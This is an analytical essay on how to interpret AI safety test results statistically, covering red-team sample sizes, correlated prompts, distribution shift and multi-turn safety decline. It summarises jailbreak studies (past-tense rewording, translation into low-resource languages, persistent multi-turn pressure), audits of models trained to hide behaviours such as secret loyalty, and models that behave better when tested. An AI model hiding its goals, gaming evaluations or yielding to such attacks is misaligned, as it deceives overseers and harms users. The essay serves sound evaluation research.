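Her limit also applies only to tests that count replies as harmful or harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead uses the probability that each query will produce the harmful behaviour, even if the behaviour doesn't appear during the test. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and those probabilities rise in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. The researchers measure the pattern on about 1,000 queries and extend it to predict the worst query among 100,000. This is a promising way to learn more from a small test, but it requires the pattern to continue well beyond the range in which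 anyone has observed it.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

If exactly one of the 520 replies is harmful, the likelihood ratio is (p₁ ÷ p₀) × [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]^519. The first factor is the evidence from the harmful reply, which is 2 when p₁ is twice p₀, and the second is the evidence from the 519 harmless replies. The table converts Kaur's results into changes in the odds that the chatbot has the higher harm rate.

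| Higher rate | Lower rate | After 520 clean replies | After one harmful reply in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Odds fall 14-fold | Odds fall 6.8-fold |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | Odds fall 3.7-fold | Odds fall 1.8-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | Odds fall 1.3-fold | Odds rise 1.5-fold |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | Odds fall 1.03-fold | Odds rise 1.9-fold |

A chatbot that gives harmful replies 1 percent of the time would average about five in 520 replies, while one with a 0.5 percent rate would average between two and three. Seeing none is therefore strong evidence that the chatbot has the lower rate, and seeing only one is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. This makes Kaur's finding that a clean result can outweigh an observed failure less paradoxical than it sounds.

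At a harm rate of 0.01 percent, both chatbots would usually pass, so a pass hardly distinguishes them. A failure is about twice as likely to come from the worse one. In a test of 520 prompts, a pass and a failure distinguish the chatbots equally well when the harm rate is about 0.13 percent, and doubling the number of prompts halves that rate.

The discussion so far concerns how often a chatbot does harm, which is a separate question from whether it can produce a particular harmful output at all. One reproducible failure is nearly enough to prove that it can, but no number of clean replies can prove that it can't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes red-teaming that looks for such failures as an "existence proof" and separates it from attempts to measure a rate. Confusing the two makes failures look more informative about rates than they are. Kaur calculates that this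 mistake would have made one failure seem to carry eighteen times as much evidence as a clean result, when the like-for-like figure at a rate of 0.1 percent is 1.7.

### Prompts that fail together

Test prompts are rarely independent. Test writers often make many prompts from one template by changing a noun or a setting, and a chatbot that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Ten versions of one request therefore provide less evidence than ten unrelated requests.

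The standard correction is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and r is the correlation between results in the same family, usually between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the 520 prompts came from 52 templates, with ten versions of each, and r is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57 percent to about 1.1 percent. Kaur treats this as a first approximation, and for published figures she prefers methods that model the dependence directly, such as the beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own harm rate. Under the same assumptions, that model gives a bound of about 0.8 percent.

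A clean result makes the correction harder to apply. Testers estimate r from how failures bunch together. A clean test has no failures, so they have to take a value from elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier version of the chatbot that failed more often.

Correlations measured in work other than safety testing can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gave a design effect of 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, the correlation within a rule was about 0.9. The effective sample size was therefore only about 130, and the margin of error was 7.5 percentage points,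 not the apparent 1.2. Refusals of harmful requests may cluster more or less than the answers in these studies.

Sending the same prompt repeatedly is an extreme form of clustering. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 safety prompts to two small open models, five times each in a short run and 150 times each in a long one. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe replies was almost the same in both runs, at 7.50 and 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that had looked safe in the short run, 790 produced an unsafe reply in the long run. Gemma 3n E4B gave unsafe replies only 0.63 percent of the time in both runs, but 214 of the 5,610 prompts that had looked safe in its short run produced an unsafe reply in the long run.

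A prompt that produces harm 2 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of looking safe after five tries, but only a 5 percent chance after 150. Testers therefore need to repeat prompts to learn which requests are dangerous, though they should use new prompts to estimate the overall harm rate. Broadwater and Broadwater could find a quarter of Qwen's hidden failures by retesting the 10 percent of apparently safe prompts that their software ranked as riskiest.

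Some of those failures may be scoring errors. One author scored 200 replies by hand and judged about a fifth of those the automated scorer had flagged as failures to be acceptable. With 150 replies to score for each prompt, even an occasional false alarm would eventually make a safe prompt look dangerous.

### Why a hundred probes can be one trial

Dependence between prompts is also why Kaur counts an expert's hundred adaptive messages as only one trial. If the expert misjudges which requests the chatbot's filter blocks, all hundred may fail for the same reason. A second trial needs a different attacker or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

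Miscounting the prompts in one campaign as independent tests makes a large difference. A hundred independent prompts without a failure put an upper bound of about 3 percent on the harm rate per prompt. One unsuccessful campaign puts an upper bound of 95 percent on the success rate per campaign, which is almost no bound. Five independent unsuccessful campaigns lower that bound only to 45 percent.

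A campaign can still be far more informative than a single prompt, because a good attacker may succeed nearly every time against an unsafe system. To weigh campaigns, Kaur replaces the two harm rates in the likelihood ratio with the attacker's success rates against unsafe and acceptable systems. In her example, these rates are 90 percent and 10 percent, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. With single prompts, at harm rates of 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same reduction would take about 4,400 harmless responses.

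A failed attack is weaker evidence of safety if the attacker also often breaks into acceptable systems. If the attacker succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 85 percent of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than the single campaign above. If the two rates are equal, a failed campaign is no evidence of safety. A buyer therefore needs to know a red team's success rate against acceptable systems as well as unsafe ones.

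### Trying the test on an unsafe system

To find out how often an attack works on unsafe systems, testers need to try it on a system they already know to be unsafe, called a positive control. If they can't find the harm there, failing to find it in the chatbot is no evidence that the chatbot is safe. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for adverse effects, in how many patients and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a report of zero events.

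For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models as positive controls. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to admit to it. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at the behaviour. It guessed correctly in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts.

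At these rates, a clean audit can be weak evidence that a model lacks the behaviour. Suppose the investigator never raises a false alarm, which is the most generous assumption. Someone who saw a 50 percent chance that a model had one of these behaviours should still put the chance at 39 percent after an ordinary run that found nothing, and at 30 percent after a run with the best tool that found nothing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

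Success also depended heavily on which behaviour was hidden. The ordinary investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. The best tools worked well on models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but much less well on models that learned it from example conversations. A control therefore supports a clean result only for problems similar to the one the testers planted.

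For tests of a chatbot's safeguards, an obvious control is the same model with its safeguards removed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) suggests that such tests should perhaps always include one. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. Even a published rate would overstate how often the tests catch a system that recognises them and behaves better during them.

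### Snapshot or certificate

CSET concluded from a December 2024 workshop on AI testing that red-teaming gives only a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". It can prove that a weakness exists, but people often mistake it for a guarantee that there are none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources. It adds that results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

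Kaur replies that a clean result on 299 independent prompts is more than a snapshot, because it is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 percent under the same conditions.

CSET and Kaur disagree less than they seem to. CSET's warning fits the typical red-team report, because it is mainly about people who try one strategy after another until something works. By Kaur's own rule, such an exercise may count as a single trial. Her sample sizes apply to large sets of separate prompts, so her defence fits a well-built benchmark.

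The benchmark can still certify only a modest level of safety. A harm rate just under 1 percent would allow almost 10,000 harmful replies per million prompts. For severe harms, an issuer would have to rule out much lower rates, and the number of prompts required quickly reaches the tens of thousands.

Kaur's paper is a preprint from the research group of a security company, APIsec. The mathematics is elementary, as she says, and anyone can check it. The harm rates are less certain, because she took them from sparse published estimates and applied the same ones to every test suite. Her judgement that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms depends on those estimates, because it requires knowing which harms are common, but an issuer can calculate sample sizes without them by setting p to the harm rate it wants to rule out.

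Developers could settle part of this by publishing the exact numbers of failures and trials. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both numbers. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials.

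## Whether the tests resemble real use

Kaur's sample sizes hold only if the test prompts are a fair sample of what users will send. If they aren't, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of how the chatbot answers test prompts.

Let Q be the distribution from which testers draw their prompts, and P the distribution of real conversations. If A is the set of conversations in which the system does harm, the harm rate is Q(A) in the test and P(A) in use. If none of n independent prompts from Q ends in harm, the rule of three limits Q(A) to about 3/n, but it puts no limit on P(A). In Kaur's extreme case, Q(A) is close to zero and P(A) is close to one.

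*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives include very little snow. A driver in a snowy region meets snow on nearly every trip. The manufacturer could run ten times as many test drives on dry roads and still not learn how safe the car is for that driver.

An assumption that links Q and P can restore a limit. If no kind of conversation is more than k times as common in use as in the test, then

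E_P[h] ≤ k × E_Q[h]

For the hypothetical chatbot with 520 clean replies, k = 10 would raise the upper limit on the harm rate from 0.57 percent to 5.7 percent. But every test prompt was an opening message, so the test included no conversations with a second turn, and no finite k is large enough to account for them.

Srivastava uses another link between the test and real use, the total variation distance τ. This is the largest difference, over all sets of conversations, between a set's share of the test and its share of use. The harm rates in the test and in real use can differ by at most τ. A τ of 2 percent would raise the chatbot's limit from 0.57 to 2.57 percent, so for rare harms the test would have to match real use almost perfectly.

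### Two agents with identical transcripts

Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, makes the argument for agents. An agent's next action depends on its history, meaning everything that has happened in the run so far, and its policy is the rule that turns a history into an action. The evaluator wants to certify that the risk from policy π in use is no more than r, or R_deploy(π) ≤ r. A made-up agent that issues refunds can illustrate the steps:

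1. The test reaches only some histories. In this case the payment tool always works during the test, so no history contains a payment error.
2. Real use also reaches a set of bad histories, B, that the test can't reach. Here, B consists of runs in which the payment tool reports an error after the money has already gone out.
3. A safe policy hands these cases to a person.
4. An unsafe policy copies the safe one on every history that the test can reach. On B, it sends the refund again and again until the error clears.
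5. In the test, the two policies produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities, so any pass mark will pass both equally often.
6. If the repeated refunds push the risk in use above r, the evaluator has certified an agent for which the claim is false.

The evaluator has made no statistical mistake, and neither more episodes nor a more careful reading of the logs would help.

If test episodes can reach B but rarely do, running more of them helps, but slowly. Liu shows that when each episode reaches B with probability ε, reliable detection takes on the order of 1/ε episodes. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a 95 percent chance of reaching B at least once takes about 3/ε episodes. If the payment tool fails in one test episode in 10,000, that is about 30,000 episodes.

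But ε describes how often the test reaches B, which may be far less often than users do. If users hit the payment error once in every hundred runs, 300 runs of real use would probably reveal it.

Srivastava calculates how wrong an estimate based on test results can be. Suppose two chatbots differ only on inputs with a certain feature, which appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but in half of all real conversations. On those inputs, one chatbot always does harm and the other never does. A test of 520 prompts has a 95 percent chance of containing no such input. By Srivastava's formula, any method of using that test to estimate the rate of harm in real use will be off by at least 12 percentage points on average for at least one of the two chatbots.

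Srivastava proves that choosing each prompt based on earlier replies doesn't help testers if the dangerous inputs are scattered at random among all possible inputs. But users then come across those inputs as rarely as testers do, on average. To make the inputs both common in use and impossible for testers to find, Srivastava has to assume a cryptographic trigger that only someone with a secret key can produce. Most real failures probably share a topic, language or phrasing, which gives a skilled red-teamer something to look for.

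### Would training produce such an agent?

The obvious objection to Liu's theorem is that nobody would end up with the unsafe policy by accident, because it matches the safe policy perfectly wherever the tester can look and fails only elsewhere. Training doesn't set a model's behaviour separately for each situation, so a model that has learned to pass one kind of payment problem to a person will probably do the same with similar problems. Srivastava accepts that the equivalent models in *Fundamental Limits* are worst cases and that the proofs don't imply ordinary trained models behave like them.

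*The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers a similar complaint about its deliberately unrealistic examples. It asks readers who are sure that the examples don't apply to current models how they know. An answer based on how developers train models relies on information from outside the test. The objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but adds the assumption that trained models carry safe behaviour over into situations nobody tested. Researchers can check whether that assumption is true.

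The tests appear to partly resemble real use. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got round a model's safety training. Requests in languages that are uncommon in the training data can have the same effect, and neither weakness was intentional.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests in English also refuses them in other languages. The test gave 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, to a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Software translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a second model labelled the replies as safe or unsafe. In English, none of the 75 replies was unsafe, which puts an upper limit of about 3.9 percent on the harm rate for such requests.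 In the other languages, 35 of 375 replies were unsafe (9.3 percent), with rates from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali.

More than 90 percent of the translated requests therefore got a safe reply, a far higher share than Liu's unsafe policy would produce in its bad set. But if the labels are right, an English certificate of a harm rate below 4 percent would have been wrong for these requests in all five other languages.

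That last condition matters because nobody who speaks Yoruba checked the six replies behind the highest Yoruba figure, 24 percent on one subset of 25 requests. Gaikwad's significance test (p = 0.0013) also treats the 375 prompts as independent, although they are 75 requests in five translations. The experiment originally included another 25 requests, for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, but Gaikwad left them out of the results. The model couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics, so its failure to reproduce a song in Yoruba wasn't evidence about its safety.

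A model that recognised tests and behaved better in them would resemble Liu's unsafe policy much more closely than a model that is only weaker in Yoruba.

### Precedents in cryptography and medicine

Gaikwad argues that two older fields made the same mistake of evaluating something correctly and then relying on the result in situations nobody had evaluated.

For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system mainly by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that nearly all of it exploited faulty implementation, deployment mistakes, or the way staff handled the machines, rather than weaknesses in the mathematics. Later researchers learned to recover secret keys by timing a device's calculations or measuring the current it drew, and to break systems by provoking hardware errors. According to Gaikwad, these attacks came from people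 with backgrounds in areas that cryptographers had ruled out of scope.

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993, so data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, and manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

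Gaikwad concludes that AI benchmarks reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote them and seldom reveal harms those people left out, and that automated attacks can't fix this because they search only the categories they are given. The remedy is to use evaluators who work in other languages and countries.

The comparison works well as a warning about validity. The oximeters were accurate for the people on whom manufacturers calibrated them, so a buyer who saw only the calibration data would have had no reason to worry. A buyer who sees only the 520 clean replies would likewise have no reason to worry.

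Gaikwad chose the cases because they had gone wrong, so they can't show how often tests fail to carry over to real use. The oximeter case also only weakly supports the proposed remedy. Researchers had documented the bias by 2005, and manufacturers didn't fix it. More evaluators would have added little to what specialists already knew, but a rule requiring manufacturers to act might have helped. Gaikwad similarly argues that both fields changed through new funding, venues and mandates, and that goodwill was not enough.

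Gaikwad's own experiment counts somewhat against the third conclusion. It used translation software on an English list of harms and found failures in about two hours on a personal computer. Automation that works from an existing list may still miss harms that people would recognise only from living in a particular place, but the experiment didn't test for any.

Developers can also learn from incidents after release about harms missing from their tests. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, and points out that the failure rate of 9.3 percent is far below the 79 percent that Yong and colleagues measured for GPT-4 in 2023, although the two studies used different models. But incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so a harm in Swahili is less likely to reach the developer.

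### How closely test prompts match real ones

Kaur compared the attack prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. She measured similarity separately by the distinctive words that prompts share and by their meaning as a small language model represents it. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the real queries.

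Some of that gap would appear for any collection of prompts on one theme. Real questions about cooking, for example, resemble one another more than they resemble chatbot traffic as a whole. On two further measures, which compare entire collections, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from the real queries. That supports Kaur's conclusion that the two benchmarks together don't represent real use, but it fits less well with her description of them as partly redundant.

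Kaur stresses that her comparison also covers only ordinary traffic. An attack benchmark is supposed to differ from ordinary questions, and it could still closely match what real attackers send. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging existing benchmarks.

Attack prompts don't test for harm to people who ask innocent questions. A defender of these benchmarks might argue that the mismatch with real use only makes the benchmarks stricter, since a chatbot that refuses the worst requests testers can think of should have no trouble with ordinary ones. That argument is reasonable only for harms that depend on a user asking for something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon.

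### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, which made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models' benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models.

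The researchers found these errors by experiment, so a suitable test could catch them before release, although the usual benchmarks were not suitable. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Bengio and colleagues' inference that some harms are discovered only after release.

In the report's other example, from medicine, Bengio and colleagues write that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 "real interactions". Bhimani (2025), chief medical officer of the developer, Hippocratic AI, describes 6,234 licensed American clinicians (5,969 nurses and 265 physicians) evaluating 307,038 calls with the company's AI, or about 49 calls each. The abstract of the study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, presents the work as a safety validation inspired by red-teaming, whereas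 the phrase "real interactions" suggests patients using a product.

The calls are therefore better evidence about a more realistic test than about what happens to patients. A clinician evaluating a call may notice problems that a worried patient would miss, and may speak more clearly. The company was also validating its own product. Still, whole phone calls judged by nurses are much closer to medical use than multiple-choice questions are, and the number of clinicians suggests roughly how much labor such a realistic test takes.

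### What could link a test to use

Liu concludes that behavioural tests are still useful for finding bugs and for estimating risk under the test's own conditions. To support a certificate for real use, the tests need a bridge assumption, and Liu names three kinds.

Support expansion means adding situations that users encounter but the test doesn't cover. For example, testers of the refund agent would make the payment tool fail. Logs of real use are the best guide to what a test has left out. Field testing, in which evaluators study a system in its working environment, can also reveal situations that nobody thought to include. The ARIA programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology combines field testing with model testing and red-teaming, so evaluators can compare the results of all three. No expansion will be complete, because people keep finding new uses for general-purpose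 systems.

Another option is to leave the test as it is and restrict the system. If the payment service rejects a second refund on the same order, an agent following the unsafe policy can't refund anyone twice. An auditor can confirm such a rule by inspecting and testing the payment service. A restriction can also keep use within what was tested, for example by ending every conversation at the longest length that testers tried. Restrictions are probably the most dependable way to link the test to real use when a simple rule can describe the harm, which isn't the case for unsafe medical advice.

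The remaining kind is trusted evidence from somewhere other than the system's behaviour, such as its internal workings. Srivastava analyses a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal state and reports whether the model is in its dangerous mode. The probe's quality is

γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1

where sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases it flags and specificity is the share of safe cases it leaves alone. Estimating the harm rate in use to within ε_R, with a probability η of missing that target, takes at most

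m = (18 ÷ (γ² × ε_R²)) × ln(12/η)

samples each from the test and from real use. For a probe that is right 90 percent of the time in both kinds of case, an error of one percentage point and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 1.5 million of each. The true requirement may be much lower, since the formula gives a number that is enough, not the smallest that would do. The figure also deserves some caution because the proof, in a preprint, stops partway through to correct an earlier version of the bound. The larger difficulty is that the method needs samples of real use, which an issuer usually lacks before release. Bengio and colleagues add that current methods for interpreting a model's internal workings rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

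The most direct support for relying on a test would be a record of successful prediction. Kaur points out that medicine accepts a substitute measure, such as a blood test, only if it predicts the outcome that matters in the patients concerned. An issuer could similarly follow several dozen graded chatbots after release and check whether those with better grades do less harm per conversation, instead of assuming that they do. The result would apply only to similar chatbots and users.

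An issuer without any such link can still disclose what is missing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate as a reliability figure with a confidence level, the assumptions behind it, and its scope. The scope specifies the mix of tasks, the model versions, and how the system's parts connect. The certificate applies only within that scope, so it lapses when the developer upgrades the model. For the chatbot, the scope would be one version of the product and single opening messages like those the testers used.

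Once an issuer has written down the scope, the operator can check whether real use stays inside it. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues proposed this for conventional software in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016). Engineers can prove before release that a component works if its surroundings behave as expected, but they can't confirm that the surroundings do so until the component is in place. A monitor then watches the surroundings and raises an alarm when they behave differently. Sokolsky and colleagues also have engineers verify the monitor to rule out false alarms. For the chatbot, even a simple monitor that counted turns would raise an alarm the first time a user sent a second message.

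## What happens to safety in long conversations

A chatbot's second reply depends on everything that came before it. For each reply, the software feeds the model the whole conversation so far, and the model continues that text. If s stands for the developer's standing instructions, u for a user's message and a for a reply, the model draws reply number t from the distribution

P(a_t | s, u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, …, u_t)

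A single-turn test only samples the model's first reply given the system prompt and the user's first message, P(a_1 | s, u_1). By turn 50, the input also contains 49 earlier user messages and 49 model replies. If the model agreed to play a character at turn 5, or treated a user's false belief as fact at turn 20, that text is still in the input. The model can therefore refuse a request at turn 1 and answer the same request at turn 50, even though nobody has changed the model.

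In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) suggest why long conversations might weaken safety. Developers do most safety training on short exchanges that contain one harmful request. In a long conversation, the model's earlier concessions stay in the text and may lead it to make more. Models also tend to go along with positions that users keep repeating, and they use information unevenly across a long text.

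But a longer history can also improve safety. A user who asks for the same dangerous advice five times makes their purpose much clearer than one who asks once. So the mechanism alone isn't enough to predict whether safety will fall or rise.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco security researchers Conley and Chang (2026) ran both single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. For the single-turn tests, they sent each model 2,006 separate adversarial prompts. They also ran 1,456 multi-turn conversations, containing 6,986 attacks, in which the attacker could adapt each message to the model's last reply.

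The attack success rate is the share of prompts or attacks that achieved the attacker's aim. It ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent for single prompts and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent for multi-turn attacks. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
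| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

For eight of the 15 models, the success rates of single-turn and multi-turn attacks differed by more than 15 percentage points. Five of those models did worse in conversation, but Amazon's three Nova models did much better. Attacks on Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest success rate with single prompts and the lowest over multiple turns. A buyer who compared only single-turn scores would probably have ruled out the model that best resisted attacks in conversation.

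The Nova results also suggest that the two tests differ in more than length, because extra attempts should not have made the attackers less successful if they had opened with the same prompts. Cisco's single prompts use a trick such as impersonation in one message, whereas its multi-turn attacks develop over several, so the gaps partly reflect different attacks. The study is good evidence that a single-turn score can't replace a multi-turn one, but weaker evidence that length itself makes models less safe.

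Cisco counts about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so the attacks are probably not independent. But even if each of the roughly 97 conversations per model counted as a single trial, the margin of error for GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would be about plus or minus 9 percentage points, and even the low end of that range would be far above 2.74 percent.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits from alarming results. It also chose prompts partly for their high success rates and tested the models without the filters and instructions a finished product would add. Conley and Chang warn against treating the rates as estimates of how often harm happens in real use.

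They found that turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30 to 43.47 percent. A certificate earned with reasoning on would therefore be of very little use to a customer who uses the model with reasoning off, and customers may not know the setting exists.

### Fifty-one replies to a persistent attacker

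Salmani and Lewis studied much longer conversations. They tested three fairly small models with openly available weights on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and an automatic classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. They measured depth by counting messages from both speakers, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st.

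For the short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message from either speaker, down to depth 11. This produced a tree with 2,048 complete paths, and they built ten trees for each model and request. A full tree to depth 101 would be impossibly large, so for the long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request.

| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
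|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first six replies and by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45. For these models, a six-turn test would have shown most of the decline found in a 51-turn test.

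The first-reply figures are less certain than they look because they come from only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees. Even if all 20 were safe, that would be compatible with a harm rate of up to 14 percent. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the later decline.

A bigger worry is that a classifier may label a harmless late reply unsafe when it scores the reply together with the harmful messages that came earlier. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this and describe their comparison of scoring with and without the context as only an initial check. No human reviewed the labels. The figures also include replies that came after the first failure, so they are not the hazards that survival analysis estimates.

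The decline could also have come from an attacker who improved with practice. But for much of the conversation after depth 30 or 40, the classifier labelled about half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. That is consistent with the accumulated text contributing to the decline, although an innocent-looking follow-up question can still pursue the original request. The design can't separate the effect of length from the effect of persistence, because every long conversation was also a long attack. It also included only two requests, so it can't show how common the decline is.

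### Two models that diverged within four turns

Some models become safer under the same kind of pressure. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) turned 466 questions that patients might ask, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound, into four-turn conversations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the follow-up messages to try to extract unsafe advice.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe first replies in 34.8 percent of conversations and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31.8 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.43). By turn 4, the unsafe rate had risen to 78.8 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and fallen to 4.1 percent for Claude, a 19-fold difference. Claude explicitly described the user's tactics as manipulation in 0.9 percent of its first replies and 38.8 percent of its fourth replies.

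Much of the pressure was simple. About half of the attacker's second messages only restated the request. A separate run used follow-ups fixed in advance, which added urgency, a claim of authority and then an emotional appeal. GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate still rose from 34.5 to 58.6 percent. An anxious patient who wasn't trying to break any rules might say much the same things.

Claude's improvement depended on which model wrote the attacking follow-ups. When another copy of Claude wrote them, 49.4 percent of the chatbot's replies at turn 2 were unsafe, compared with 28.3 percent when GPT-4o-mini did. The results for later turns are unusable because the attacking copy refused more and more often, reaching 54 percent of conversations by turn 4, and the software passed its refusals to the chatbot as if a user had written them. A red team that missed this would have counted the chatbot's harmless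 answers as evidence of safety.

The scoring model received only the latest message and reply, so earlier text could not have biased it as it might have biased Llama Guard. However, the scorer was GPT-4o-mini, the same model that carried out the attacks, and it may have scored replies to its own messages too leniently. Neither chatbot had a developer's instructions or filters. When Sheoran and Hao added a classifier that attached a warning to risky messages, GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate at turn 4 fell from 78.8 to 26.6 percent, but the classifier also flagged 45 percent of harmless questions.

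*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical safety in Japanese, found that the median safety score across models fell from about 9.5 at the first turn to 6.5 at the second and 5.5 at the third. Models specialised in medicine dropped below 4. A median can hide a model that improves, as Claude did against GPT-4o-mini.

### Accepting false premises

A conversation can also go wrong without an attacker, if the chatbot accepts a false belief and builds on it. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues invented nine users and ran each through three 12-turn conversations. The chatbot received periodic prompts to stay grounded in one conversation, a one-off safety instruction in another, and neither in the third. Language models scored each conversation from −1 to 4 for how far the chatbot confirmed unsupported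 beliefs.

The periodic prompts lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95 percent interval 0.32 to 0.73). The researchers detected no difference between the periodic prompts and the one-off instruction, but a study with nine invented users could miss a modest difference. Each score covers a whole conversation, so the pilot can't show whether the chatbot became more credulous from one turn to the next.

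### What OpenAI has said and changed

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example is a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but gives an answer that violates its safeguards after many more messages. Companies have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products, so the statement is credible evidence that the problem exists. However, it gives no failure rates and doesn't specify how long a conversation must be before safeguards weaken.

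Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported OpenAI's statement alongside a lawsuit by a California couple, Matt and Maria Raine, who allege that ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Neither their allegation nor OpenAI's general statement establishes what happened in Adam's conversations.

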